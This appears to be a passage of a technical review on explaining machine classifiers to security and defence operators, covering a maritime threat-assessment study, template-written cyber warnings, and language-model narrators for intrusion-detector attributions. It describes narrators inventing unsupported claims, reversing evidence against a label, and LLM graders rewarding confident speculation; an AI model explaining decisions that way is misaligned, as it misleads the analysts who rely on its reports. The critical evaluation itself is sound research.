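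Ordinary classifiers can therefore label unfamiliar objects wrongly with high confidence. Calibration on familiar data does not solve this, because the data used to test it contained no attack craft. Meyers and colleagues describe calibrated classifiers that were also trained on pictures outside the known classes, to make them less confident about such pictures. However, the participants saw only cats and dogs, so the experiment did not test whether this training protects people from confident errors about unfamiliar objects. An enemy can also field equipment that resembles none of the extra training examples.

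A written reason can expose such an error if the operator knows something that the classifier does not, as the analyst knew about the enemy's camouflage. For example, if the text cites the vessel's hull as the reason for "fishing boat", an operator who can see that nobody is aboard has grounds to doubt the classification. The 95 per cent figure alone does not show that the classification was based on the hull.

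To be useful, a score has to vary with the chance that a label is wrong. A score that is the same for every label, such as an overall test result, is of little use even if it is perfectly calibrated.

### A model of an expert and a model of its mistakes

Cognitive Shadow, a decision aid from Canadian researchers and the defence company Thales, estimates this chance with a separate model. It applies several learning algorithms to an expert's past classifications to find how the expert's decisions depend on the features of each case. It can then recommend a class before the operator decides, or object afterwards if the decision departs from the expected pattern, which may indicate a lapse.

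The second model learns when the first tends to be wrong. In an invented example, the first model disagrees with the expert on 100 of 1,000 new cases, and 40 of these errors involve the 100 vessels that sail near a port without transmitting their identity. The second model learns to assign 60 per cent reliability to these vessels and about 93 per cent to the other 900, which account for the remaining 60 errors. An operator who receives the recommendation "friendly" together with "60 per cent" knows to check the vessel again.

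An advantage of this approach is that the second model learns from actual mistakes instead of relying on the first model's own score. But it can only find errors that follow a pattern and have already occurred, so an unmanned attack craft that was absent from the 1,000 cases could mislead both models. If the expert whose judgments define correctness habitually underrates one kind of threat, the first model will reproduce that error and the second will classify it as correct.

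In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) measured how people perform without Cognitive Shadow, in preparation for a test of the system. Participants saw no recommendation, confidence figure or justification, so the results don't show whether the system works. The 35 people in the analysis, mostly university students, completed a training scenario and three others. Each scenario lasted 12 minutes and contained 30 vessels, which participants had to classify as friendly, uncertain or suspect.

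Each vessel had seven features, such as whether its identification transmitter was on, and the display marked suspicious features in red. Participants were to classify a vessel as friendly if it had up to two red features, uncertain if it had three or four, and suspect if it had five or more. After training, they had to apply this rule from memory. The features changed twice during a scenario, so participants had to keep checking vessels they had already classified.

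They classified about 81 per cent of the vessels correctly. Most of the errors involved the uncertain class, and participants rarely confused friendly vessels with suspect ones. The results for the three main scenarios show that one accuracy figure hides large differences between the classes:

| Class | Vessels of this class that participants recognised | Labels of this class that were right |
|---|---|---|
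| Friendly | 96–97% | 74–79% |
| Uncertain | 71–83% | 72–86% |
| Suspect | 60–75% | 93–96% |

When participants labelled a vessel "suspect", they were very likely to be right, but they gave a less threatening label to between a quarter and two-fifths of the vessels that were really suspect. Schulze and colleagues describe this as a conservative strategy of choosing the safer classification. This strategy avoids accusing harmless ships, but a navy guarding against an attack might consider it riskier. Participants may also not have chosen a strategy at all, since anyone who overlooks a red square, or does not return to a vessel after it has become more suspicious, will also rate the threat too low.

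The researchers collected these results partly as training data for Cognitive Shadow. If the program learns from the participants' answers rather than from the rule, it could reproduce their tendency to underrate threats. Because the task has known correct answers, the researchers can check whether it does.

The name of the middle class, "uncertain", could also confuse operators once the display includes confidence. In this task, "uncertain" means three or four red features, which a person can count exactly. A recommendation of "uncertain, 95 per cent confidence" would make sense under the rule but sound contradictory to an operator in a hurry.

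In the next phase, participants will receive Cognitive Shadow's recommendations, and in the phase after that, each recommendation will include a confidence value. The researchers will then measure trust as well as performance, workload and situational awareness. They hope the confidence value will also correct overconfidence, since participants were more confident in their answers to true-or-false questions about the scenarios than their accuracy warranted. Neither phase includes written justifications, so the experiment can show what a confidence value adds to a recommendation but not whether it helps more than a justification would.

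## Template-written explanations of fused cyber warnings

A cyber warning may combine the outputs of many programs, which a single confidence value does not show. For example, one program might count posts on a forum and another score their tone, while a fusion module merges the results into one warning. An analyst who doubts the warning needs to know which programs contributed to it and what data they used. In *SPLAIN* (Simplified Plaintext Language for Actionable and Informative Narratives), Kazakova, Hwang and colleagues (2023) describe a generator that uses templates to write this information in English.

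### Forecasting attacks from public text

SPLAIN is one component of ELLIPSE, a system that forecasts cyber attacks from tweets, websites and other public text. The defence contractor Leidos developed ELLIPSE with several research partners. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research funding agency, funded the work through its CAUSE programme, which aimed to give warnings hours to weeks earlier than existing methods. Leidos (2016) valued its contract at up to $14 million.

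The plans in IARPA's *Cyber-Attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers' Day* (2015) required each warning to state the probability, type and time of an attack and, if possible, the attacker and the target. They did not allow people to write or filter warnings before the system sent them. Each warning also needed an audit trail listing the relevant evidence and its weights.

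The plans allowed just under half of a team's warnings to be false in the first phase and just under a tenth in the third. Users of a system that barely met the first target would therefore have to reject almost half of its warnings. IARPA wanted potential users to judge the context supplied with the warnings, but its numerical milestones covered only the warnings' timing, accuracy and completeness, so a team could meet them all without providing useful explanations.

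### From the fused warning back to a tweet

Data pass through ELLIPSE in four stages:

1. The system collects raw data, such as files, tweets and web pages.
2. Sensors count, score, flag or filter these data.
3. Warning generators turn the sensors' results into individual warnings. Some also use raw data or a language resource such as GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers.
4. The fusion module combines related warnings into one.

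SPLAIN works through the stages in reverse, following identification tags from the fused warning to the individual warnings, then to the sensors and the raw data. It then fills in templates with the information it collects. The reader sees the overall warning first and can expand it to see the explanation, down to a single tweet.

Kazakova and colleagues illustrate the two lowest levels with a sensor that measures outrage. The sensor found two trigger words in tweets about an unnamed "target X". One tweet called some new policies "pure insanity", and the other called a change "an attack on my wallet". For each tweet, the sensor computed three scores:

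| Trigger word | Affect | Intensity | Outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "insanity" | 46% | 55.8% | 71.66% |
| "attack" | 60% | 41% | 70.15% |
| Average | 53% | 48.4% | 70.91% |

The template puts the three averages into a sentence about target X. A reader who expands the sentence sees the trigger words, the tweets and each tweet's scores, and can confirm that the averages are correct. The paper gives no formula for the outrage scores, which are higher than the other two scores for every tweet, so the reader cannot check them.

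Expanding the text helps an analyst see that the second tweet complains about money and has nothing to do with hacking. But if the analyst discards it, the average outrage rises from 70.91 to 71.66 per cent, even though half the evidence is gone. The average does not depend on the number of tweets, so tweets from two angry people or from 2,000 could produce the same sentence.

An analyst who reads only the sentence will miss all this, and might mistake 70.91 per cent for the probability of an attack. The naval officers who tested the US Navy's evidence display mostly looked at the upper half of the screen, so busy analysts may not open every level. Even so, when *APOLLO* (2024) tested phishing warnings written by a language model, users' questionnaire answers indicated that they might prefer more detail on demand.

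### Why should outrage predict an attack?

The scores and trigger words justify the claim that two people are angry with target X. But the warning is that somebody will attack target X, and the sample text gives no reason to infer this from their anger.

ELLIPSE's designers did have a reason, which *Probabilistic forecasting in the presence of noisy and conflicting evidence* (Memory, 2016) presents as a "mini-theory" of a cyber attack, using the example of anti-whaling protesters who hacked the Japanese prime minister's website. Discontent grows, a plan takes shape, the attackers list their targets and attack, and someone claims credit. If the warning included this sequence, an analyst could see that the two tweets match only the first stage and look for signs of a plan or a target list.

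The evidence for a link between online sentiment and cyber attacks is modest. *Understanding Cyber Attack Behaviors with Sentiment Information on Social Media* (2018) connects sentiment with well-known attacks by politically motivated hackers, but we can't tell from these cases how often anger is not followed by an attack. Deb, Lerman and Ferrara (2018), in *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment*, studied hackers' own forums, where an angry post is more likely to come from someone able to carry out an attack. They tested their method on attack data from only two organisations, and they note that attacks are hard to predict accurately because attackers usually try to hide their traces. CAUSE's manager, Robert Rahmer, told Daly (2019) that social-media signals showed promise but were weak individually.

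As with the mine hunters' program, most warnings from a weak signal can be false when real attacks are rare. An analyst would learn more from the percentage of high-outrage companies that are later attacked than from the affect and intensity scores.

Analysts might not learn that percentage from experience. Rahmer also told Daly that security teams' subjective judgments affected how they detected, classified and reported attacks, which made it hard to establish what had happened. Analysts may therefore lack the clear feedback from which students learned to use the reconnaissance robot's confidence figure.

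### The missing weights

The sample text also omits how much the outrage contributed to the fused warning. In the 2016 design that Memory describes, which may have changed later, the fusion module used Probabilistic Soft Logic, a set of weighted if-then rules in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. The module searched for the truth values that broke the rules least, counting each violation in proportion to the rule's weight.

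Take an invented rule with a weight of 2: if people are outraged at target X, and hackers have a new way to break into its software, then somebody will attack it. Let the outrage have a truth value of 0.71 and the new method 0.80. The logic combines the two conditions by adding their values and subtracting 1, which gives 0.51. The rule is broken to the extent that the value for "attack" falls short of 0.51. A second rule, with a weight of 1, assumes that there will be no attack, so any value above 0 breaks it. The module compares the totals:

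Attack = 0: (2 × 0.51) + (1 × 0) = 1.02

Attack = 0.51: (2 × 0) + (1 × 0.51) = 0.51

No other value gives a lower total than 0.51, so the module assigns 0.51 to "attack". If the first rule had a weight of 0.5, a value of 0 would give a total of 0.255, and a value of 0.51 would still give 0.51. The module would then assign 0 and predict no attack, even though the sensors' readings and every sentence about them would be the same.

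An explanation can describe the sensors accurately and still leave out what determined the classification. With weighted rules, a template could print the decisive rule and its weight, as IARPA's audit trail required. Kazakova and colleagues aim to justify assertions at every level, but their sample output starts at the sensor and includes no weights.

### When the text can describe only the method

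Kazakova and colleagues concede that designers cannot always identify a direct causal link between a machine-learning model's inputs and its output. In such cases, they write, the explanation can describe only the general method, such as the type of model and its training data. The outrage example already includes a description of this kind for each trigger word, namely that the sensor used the circumplex model, a psychological scheme that arranges emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are.

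That sentence is the same for every warning from the sensor, so analysts cannot use it to tell which warnings are wrong. It may still help an analyst who knows the method's weaknesses, for instance that a program looking for angry words can misread a joke.

Designers have more options than this concession suggests. They can measure how sensitive the output is to each input, as earlier decision aids did with sensor reports. They can also choose a fusion method that is easier to explain. In *Bayesian Networks for Interpretable Cyberattack Detection*, Yang, Hoffman and Brown combine evidence of intrusions in a network of variables linked by probabilities, and cite its interpretability as one reason for choosing it.

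Kazakova and colleagues also conclude that the designers of each component must specify how and why it produces its results, as well as what they are. This is sound advice for any system that fuses detectors, because a template can only print reasons that the components have recorded.

Kazakova and colleagues wanted warnings to be more convincing because existing systems offered little beyond threat levels and confidence values, but their paper reports no test with operators. If nearly half of the warnings are false, more convincing text could easily do harm unless it also helps analysts reject the false ones.

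### Templates rewritten by a language model

Security analysts also write longer reports about attackers, their tools and their methods. *AGIR* (Perrina, Marchiori and colleagues, 2023) automates this work by combining templates with a language model. The team came from the University of Padua and the Italian defence company Leonardo.

AGIR starts from a graph in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat data. The graph's nodes are entities, such as malicious programs or internet addresses, and its links are the relationships between them. The user chooses one of four report types: an overview, a report on one subject, a timeline or a report on vulnerabilities. The program selects the relevant entities, retrieves what a database holds about them and fills in a template. It then sends the result to ChatGPT with instructions to make it more fluent without changing the information.

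Perrina and colleagues generated 12 reports from 12 graphs and compared them with the graphs by hand. They found no invented information (a precision of 1.000) and very few omissions (a recall of 0.993). This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if a fifth of all reports contained invented information, finding none in 12 would not be very surprising. Perrina and colleagues describe how they checked for omissions but not how they checked for invented information.

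The study measured fluency with a score called SLOR, which takes the log probability that a language model assigns to a sentence, subtracts the log probability of its words taken separately, and adjusts for length. The subtraction keeps rare words, such as the names of malicious programs, from lowering the score. The template text scored 2.16, about the same as an earlier rule-based tool (2.13), and ChatGPT's version scored 2.75. SLOR does not measure truth, so a sentence with the wrong group named as the attacker can score as well as a correct one.

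Thirty-eight Leonardo analysts then rated unlabelled reports from all three sources. They were not timed writing real reports, but they estimated that they needed an average of 127.3 minutes to write one from scratch, 79.6 minutes if they started from the template text and 74.3 if they started from ChatGPT's version. The templates thus account for about nine-tenths of the expected saving. For reports on one subject, the analysts expected ChatGPT's version to take slightly longer to finish than the template text.

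The analysts' ratings of correctness are more worrying for trust calibration. ChatGPT had instructions to keep the information unchanged, and the manual check found a few omissions and no additions. Yet the analysts rated its version as more correct than the template text. The average rating rose from 3.77 to 3.90 out of 5 in the paper's summary, but from 3.48 to 4.13 when calculated from the ratings listed for each report type. The summary appears to have swapped the correctness and fluency ratings. The analysts could see the graphs, so clearer prose may have made the facts easier to verify, but it may also have made the same facts seem more credible.

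### Accurate reports of a wrong label

AGIR's precision and recall measure how closely the report matches the graph, not whether the graph is correct. If a classifier wrongly linked a hospital's server to a criminal network and the graph contained that link, a report that described the server as part of the network would count as fully accurate. The report would not mention the basis for the link, the classifier's confidence in it, or any evidence against it.

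An analyst needs that information to decide whether to accept or reject the label, but AGIR can provide it only if someone has entered it in the database. Perrina and colleagues also suggest filling the database automatically, with software that extracts entities and relationships from existing reports. Any mistakes the software made would then appear in AGIR's text, stated as fact.

A language model that rewrites template text could introduce a subtler error by adding a causal claim. For example, a template might state that a server contacted a bank on Monday and that the bank lost data on Wednesday, and the model might join the two facts with "as a result". Every entity and date would still match the graph, so a check that only looks for each item in the report would miss the added claim.

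### Consistency against fluency

Templates make warnings easy to compare, because any difference in text between two warnings from the same template reflects a difference in the data. Engineers can also check the template's wording once instead of in every warning, and SPLAIN's tags connect each figure to the record it came from. AGIR loses some of these benefits in its second step, because ChatGPT returns new prose and the design has no step that links each sentence back to the graph.

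One argument against templates is that people dislike reading them. Users in the *APOLLO* study found all the warnings written by a language model more interesting than a manually written explanation. However, a more interesting warning does not necessarily lead to better judgment, and stiff wording matters less in a two-line warning than in a long report. The analysts' time estimates suggest that even in long reports, most of the practical benefit comes from collecting and arranging the facts.

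Writing and maintaining the templates is a more serious drawback. SPLAIN reduces this work by sorting sensors into four types (counters, scorers, event detectors and repositories), so that similar sensors can share a format. Perrina and colleagues consider maintenance a weakness of their own templates and propose training a language model to write the first draft instead. Their ChatGPT step cost only about a quarter of a US cent per report.

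But making explanations easier to write does not supply missing reasons. ELLIPSE's mini-theory of protest would not explain an attack by a gang that wants money and has no grievance, so someone would have to work out a different account before any program could express it. For the outrage sensor, the designers would first have to establish how often that much anger comes before an attack.

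## Language models that explain ensemble intrusion detectors

Many intrusion detectors are ensembles trained on past traffic, so they do not record reasons that a template could print. Designers instead calculate feature attributions after the classification, and some use a language model, called a narrator, to put these numbers into prose. The narrator does not help classify the traffic, and its only information about the alert comes from its prompt.

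### Why an ensemble has no single rule

A decision tree classifies a connection by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether there were more than 20 failed logins. The results determine the label, and together they form a rule that a program can print.

A random forest contains many such trees. According to *A Framework for Detection and Classification of Attacks on Surveillance Cameras* (2025), each tree is trained on a random part of the data with a different set of features, and the forest outputs the average or majority of their predictions. Boosting instead trains the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Designers can also combine different kinds of models through voting, or through stacking, which trains another model to weigh their outputs.

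Ensembles are popular because they are often accurate. *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset* (Zarkadis and Douligeris, 2026) compares 18 models on drone network traffic by F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most attacks and raises few false alarms. XGBoost, a boosting program, scored highest on the test data, with 95.0 per cent. A random forest scored 94.1 per cent, and logistic regression, which only adds up weighted inputs, scored 47.1. But a stacked ensemble of three simple models scored only 62.7, so combining models does not guarantee a good detector.

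In a random forest of 300 trees, each connection follows 300 paths with different tests and thresholds. Listing every path would not help an analyst understand the classification, and showing only one would misrepresent the rest. A boosted ensemble is even harder to put into words because each later tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so its rules mean little on their own.

Combining scores also hides disagreement. If three models give a connection scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the mean is 0.7, the same as if all three had given 0.7. Suppose only the third model was trained on the company's nightly backups. If the connection is a backup, the 0.4 is the best clue that the label "attack" is wrong. The display could report the disagreement: "Two of three models rate this connection as an attack (0.9 and 0.8). The third, which was trained on backup traffic, rates it as more likely benign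 (0.4)."

*Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model that does something similar for radio signals. Several models classify the same signal, and the language model is prompted to identify where they agree and disagree and to keep to their predictions. It then lowers its confidence in ambiguous cases. Because the classifiers all receive the same input, any differences come from the classifiers themselves. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, however, since a faulty receiver could cause errors in all of them at once.

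### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP, the most widely used attribution program, applies a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team and the detector's score is the winnings. The Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of inputs that does not contain i, including the empty group. There are n inputs, |S| of them in the group, and v(S) is the detector's average output when it has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in v when i joins S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in v from adding i, taken over all orders.

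A detector might add 2 points only if a connection involves many failed logins and happens at night. Whichever of these two inputs is considered first adds nothing, and the other then adds 2. Averaged over both orders, each input contributes 1 point, and the two values add up to the 2 points. The sensitivity analysis in earlier decision aids removes one piece of evidence at a time, so it would have credited each input with 2 points, or 4 in all.

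Shapley values always add up, but a sentence based on them can still mislead. "The failed logins added 1 point" correctly reports the logins' Shapley value, but omits that the logins count only in combination with the hour. An analyst who learns that the user works nights, and so discounts the hour, would expect that 1 point to remain, but the full 2 points would disappear.

Inputs that measure nearly the same thing share credit, which can make each look unimportant. Zarkadis and Douligeris therefore removed inputs with a correlation of 0.7 or more before calculating the attributions.

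They also examined a case in which XGBoost misclassified a wormhole attack, in which hostile nodes secretly relay traffic between them, as a blackhole attack, in which a node discards traffic. Delay, variation in delay and the number of hops were all high, as they often are in both attacks. The rate of dropped packets pointed to a blackhole, and the destination port pointed to a wormhole. An explanation such as "blackhole, because of high delay and dropped packets" would have given an analyst true reasons to accept the wrong label. The explanation would have had to specify which evidence distinguishes the two attacks to show that the label was doubtful.

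### One alert as a template and as a narrative

Boosted ensembles usually add up their trees' outputs in log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of an attack. In the following invented alert, the base is the detector's average output before it considers this connection:

| Input | Contribution | Running total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
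| 40 failed logins in five minutes | +2.1 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Connection at 3 a.m. | +0.9 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Registered company laptop | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 |

The total converts to a probability as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.1) = 0.75. A template might print this:

"Attack, 75%. Evidence for: 40 failed logins in five minutes (+2.1); connection at 3 a.m. (+0.9). Evidence against: registered company laptop (−0.5)."

A narrator might write this:

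"This connection is probably an attack (75 per cent). The strongest sign is that somebody failed to log in 40 times in five minutes before guessing the password. The 3 a.m. connection time is also suspicious. The connection came from a registered company laptop, which makes an attack less likely but does not outweigh the other evidence."

The paragraph is easier to read, and it shows how the evidence against the label compares with the rest. But nothing in the data indicates that anybody guessed the password. The laptop's owner may have changed the password, leaving a mail program to try the old one 40 times. An analyst who reads the template can still consider that explanation. The narrator's version describes a successful break-in, so an analyst who reads it may lock the account and start looking for stolen data.

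### Two early narrators

In *ChatIDS*, Jüttner, Grimmer and Buchmann (2023) used ChatGPT to explain alerts to people with no security training. Their program inserts the text of an alert into a prompt, which states that the system has detected an intrusion on a particular device. In the prompt, they instructed ChatGPT to explain the alert without technical terms, describe the consequences of ignoring it, give a list of instructions and motivate the user to act.

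One of Jüttner and colleagues' requirements was that users should be able to judge how likely the alert is to be false. The prompt makes this harder because it presents the intrusion as a fact and contains no traffic data, score or error rate. They did not expect ChatGPT to invent anything, because much of the text on the internet deals with security. That text might help ChatGPT describe a type of attack correctly, but it does not help it establish what happened on this network.

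*Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (Ziems, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the decisions of a single decision tree. The tree had a maximum depth of four and classified 98.7 per cent of the test connections correctly. The prompt contained the whole tree, the path the connection had followed through it and descriptions of the features. For comparison, a template produced one sentence for each step of the path.

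Ten evaluators with a background in machine learning or security then took a quiz on ten connections. They had to judge whether the label would have been the same if some input had been different, for example much smaller. They averaged 17.3 out of 25 with GPT-4's text and 12.4 with the template. This is better evidence than a preference rating because it tests whether readers understood what determined the label. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because there were only ten evaluators and their scores varied widely.

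The quiz had no question about whether the label was correct, so it does not show whether the text would help an analyst reject a false alarm. The method also needs a small tree and could not handle a forest of hundreds of trees. Ziems and colleagues found that explanations got worse as the tree grew and made the prompt longer.

### Replacing the ensemble with one tree

Designers can avoid this problem by training a single small tree to imitate the ensemble. This surrogate tree learns from the ensemble's labels instead of the true ones. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same label as the ensemble.

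*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) notes that an expert can inspect a decision tree that represents a detector for signs that the detector relies too heavily on a feature that would be unrealistic elsewhere. The researchers tried to build such a tree for an automated network defense program, but it did not fully represent the program's policy.

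A surrogate can also be built to imitate the detector only on inputs similar to one case. LIME, another common attribution program, makes many small changes to an input, records how the detector responds and fits a simple model to the results. *Design and Development of a Human-Centered Explainable Malware Classification System* (Ali, 2026) applied LIME to an XGBoost model that classifies Windows files. The simple model gave the same label as XGBoost for each of the 200 test files.

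Two models can assign the same labels based on different features. If all the night-time connections in the test data, and no others, had many failed logins, a surrogate that used only the hour would match a detector that used only the failed logins. The surrogate would have perfect fidelity on that data, but its rule would misdescribe how the detector works.

### ExAI5G: rules, attributions and a narrator

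*ExAI5G* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2026) combines a surrogate tree, feature attribution and a narrator to explain intrusion alerts on a 5G network. Its detector uses 29 features to classify traffic as benign or as one of eight kinds of attack. It classified 99.87 per cent of 194,829 test records correctly.

The detector is a Transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models, although ensembles did better in the same study. The Transformer's F1 score, averaged equally over the nine classes, was 0.854, compared with 0.989 for a random forest. The comparison is rough because the forest's score comes from validation data, while the Transformer's is identical to its result on the test data. Sheikhi and colleagues argue that transparency justifies the lower score, but they could have used their method to explain the random forest instead. A surrogate tree can be trained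 on any detector's labels, and a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP calculates attributions for forests and boosted trees.

The surrogate tree applies at most four tests to each record and yields 16 rules. It agrees with the Transformer on 99.72 per cent of the test records, and eight of the rules cover more than 99 per cent of them. These figures mostly reflect three classes, benign traffic and two kinds of denial-of-service attack, which make up 99.7 per cent of the records.

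The published precision and recall imply that the Transformer assigned only about 760 records to the six rarer types of attack. A tree that never predicted any of these six types would therefore agree with it on 99.6 per cent of the records. The actual tree disagrees with the Transformer on about 550 records, which could include most of the 760. One reason to suspect this is that a tree of the same depth, trained on the true labels, had an average F1 score of only 0.487. If it scored perfectly on the three common classes, it averaged only about 0.23 on the other six. The rules may therefore be least reliable for the rare attacks, which may be where analysts most need an explanation.

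For each alert, the narrator's prompt contains:

- the class that the detector predicted
- the surrogate tree's rule that the record matched
- the five most influential features, with their values and attribution scores

The scores come from Integrated Gradients. This method starts from a record of zeros (here equivalent to average traffic), moves step by step to the actual record and adds up each feature's effect on the output for the predicted class. A feature's score is positive if it supported that class and negative if it counted against it.

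Sheikhi and colleagues prompt the narrator to write three or four bullet points, each naming one feature and discussing its value and influence. To keep the text from contradicting the attributions, they also tie the wording to the attribution's sign. The narrator should describe a feature's value as "high", "large", "elevated" or "a key indicator" if the attribution is positive, and as "low", "small", "absent" or "not a concern" if it is negative.

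The instruction does not distinguish the size of a value from its effect on the score. Forty failed logins is a high number whether it raises or lowers the score. In one benign record, a timing feature had a value of 519.37 seconds and a negative attribution. One of the four narrators called this value high, but the other three called it low, which could lead an analyst to look for an unusually short time that was not in the record.

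Sheikhi and colleagues present one explanation as an example of high quality, but it misreads a negative attribution. It describes a timing value as "strongly supporting" the label of a denial-of-service attack because the value's attribution is negative, when a negative attribution is evidence against the label. Sheikhi and colleagues write that the text matches the signs of the attributions perfectly. It does by their own measure, because it uses the word "small".

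The feature with the highest average attribution is the time since the traffic recording began, and no narrator's explanation cast doubt on the detector's reliance on it. On a live network, this number depends on when somebody started recording. The detector may therefore have learned when the attacks took place in the test recording, which would not help it anywhere else. Sheikhi and colleagues interpret the feature as a sign of unusual packet timing. All four narrators' explanations described a value of 812 seconds as a key indicator of an attack, and one added that the activity had occurred "far into the past". An analyst who knew what the feature measured could have recognised the problem from the template-like list of features, but the fluent text makes the reliance on time sound like ordinary security reasoning.

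### Do the attributions match the classifier?

Shapley values and the base value must add up to the detector's score, so engineers can start by checking the sum. Ali found an average gap of about one millionth between the sum and the score over 200 files. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system, also reports a negligible gap. This check catches arithmetic errors but not values assigned to the wrong inputs. If a program swapped the values for the failed logins and the laptop in the invented alert, the total would still be 1.1.

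A stronger test is to change the input and observe what the classifier does. *ICE* (2026) reports such tests on text classifiers. Some of the tests deleted words to check whether the attributions had identified the ones that mattered. In 18 of 56 English settings with deletion, the attributions did worse than chance, mostly when they came from gradient-based methods. Some of these methods gave the most weight to minor words at the start of a sentence.

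Integrated Gradients is also gradient-based, but a traffic detector is very different from a text classifier, so the finding is a reason to test ExAI5G's attributions rather than evidence that they are wrong. Sheikhi and colleagues report how often the surrogate tree agrees with the detector, but they report no comparable test of the attributions. Checking whether the explanations look right to a reader would be a poor substitute, because in *ICE*, attributions that matched human judgments more closely were no more faithful to the model, with correlations below 0.04.

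### Does the prose match the attributions?

To check the prose, researchers usually extract each feature's rank, value and direction of influence from the text, and a program compares them with the attribution table. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, did this for five narrators that explained random forests' predictions about loans, jobs and education, all unfavourable to the person concerned.

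The narrators stated at least 90 per cent of the values correctly on every dataset. Stating the direction of a feature's influence was harder. The best narrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the direction right 98.6 per cent of the time, and the two smallest models did so 71 and 76 per cent of the time. In 86 per cent of these direction errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. An equivalent error in the invented alert would be "the attacker used a stolen company laptop".

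Reversing the sign of a negative contribution is a particularly harmful kind of error for an operator. The contribution is evidence against the label and might lead the operator to reject it. When the narrator reverses the sign, the operator loses this evidence and gets a false reason to accept the label.

Van den Bulck and colleagues trace the errors to two causes. In some cases, the narrator relied on its general knowledge instead of the table. In others, it invented a reason because the listed evidence did not support the decision. In a third of the education cases, the forest predicted that a student would fail although the three most influential features all pointed towards passing. Two narrators then presented strengths as weaknesses, writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

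Such cases arose because the researchers had set a low threshold for an unfavourable decision, a 10 per cent risk of failing. A security team that sets a low threshold, as navies do for mine detection, will also get many alerts for which most of the evidence points to harmless traffic. A language model that justifies every label would make these false alarms harder to recognise.

Earlier experiments with deliberately altered attribution tables had already suggested that narrators do this. In *How good is my story?* (2024), the errors tended to make the text sound more reasonable, for example by saying that past failures harm a student's chances. This is a serious problem when a classifier has learned something absurd, because the strangeness of its reasons may be the operator's only warning. In the earlier tank-recognition scenario, a narrator that corrected the camouflage explanation would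 have hidden what alerted the analyst.

Larger language models make fewer of these errors, and newer ones may make fewer still. But a security team may prefer a small model that it can run on its own computers, to avoid sending data outside the organization. Ali used two such models. One explained why a file was malicious by citing "the presence of relocations" and of debug information, although both features had a value of 0, meaning they were absent. It also cited the size of the file's headers, which was not among the five features listed as most influential. A language model's input may also include text that the attacker wrote.

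Ali measured faithfulness as the share of the top five features that an explanation named. Analyst-level explanations named 72.5 per cent of these features with one narrator and 30.0 per cent with the other. An explanation can score 100 per cent even if it misstates the direction of every feature's effect.

*NEURON* uses a more refined measure, the share of the total attribution that belongs to the features the text mentions. Its narratives covered 94 per cent. On this measure, too, a text can score high and still omit something important. In the invented alert, the sizes of the contributions add up to 3.5. A text that mentioned only the failed logins and the hour would cover 3.0 of that, or 86 per cent, but would leave out the only evidence that the connection is harmless.

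A narrator can correct some errors if a program points them out. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) reports a test on 100 explanations, deliberately chosen from the worst of four runs. Thirty contained at least one error of rank, direction or value, and after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had revised them twice, three did. More detailed feedback, which told the narrator how to fix each error, did not help and left nine explanations with errors.

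But this check would miss the invented claim about the password. The narrator's paragraph ranks the three features correctly and gives the right values and directions, so He and Martens' program would score it as 100 per cent faithful. To catch the claim, a check would have to compare every statement in the paragraph with the data, including statements about events that the detector has no feature for.

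### Grading by another language model

He and Martens use a language model only to extract claims, and simple rules decide whether the claims are correct. This limits the damage a language model's mistake can do. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct. They also chose an extractor from a company that made none of the narrators, because language models tend to favour text from their own family.

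Sheikhi and colleagues gave a language model more discretion. They asked Llama 3.3 to act as a security expert and rate from 1 to 5 how actionable each explanation was. Two human experts, each with more than five years of experience, also rated 20 explanations:

| Narrator | Wording matches attribution sign (0–1) | Faithfulness, experts (1–5) | Actionability, Llama 3.3 (1–5) | Actionability, experts (1–5) |
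|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.91 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.98 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.99 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

Llama 3.3 scored every narrator 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than the experts did. It ranked Qwen first, while the experts clearly preferred Phi-4. It also ranked its smaller relative, Llama 3.1, above Gemma. The experts scored Gemma higher, but only by 0.1 points, so this is at most weak evidence of bias towards related models.

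The grader's instructions are a bigger problem than its generosity. Llama 3.3 receives only the explanation, without the record or the attributions, so it cannot check whether a statement is true. Its instructions reserve the top score for text that suggests a type of attack or a next step, and assign a 2 to text that mentions a value without any security context. Under these rules, the template for the invented alert would probably score 2 or 3. The narrator's paragraph would score higher, partly because its false claim about the password makes the alert sound like a particular kind of attack. A developer who chose a narrator by these scores would favor confident speculation.

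He and Martens avoided using a language model to judge the overall coherence of their texts, citing earlier findings that such judges are sensitive to prompt wording and can be inconsistent. A grader that received the data with the text, and listed unsupported statements instead of giving a score, would address the problem with ExAI5G's grader. People would still have to check a sample of its work.

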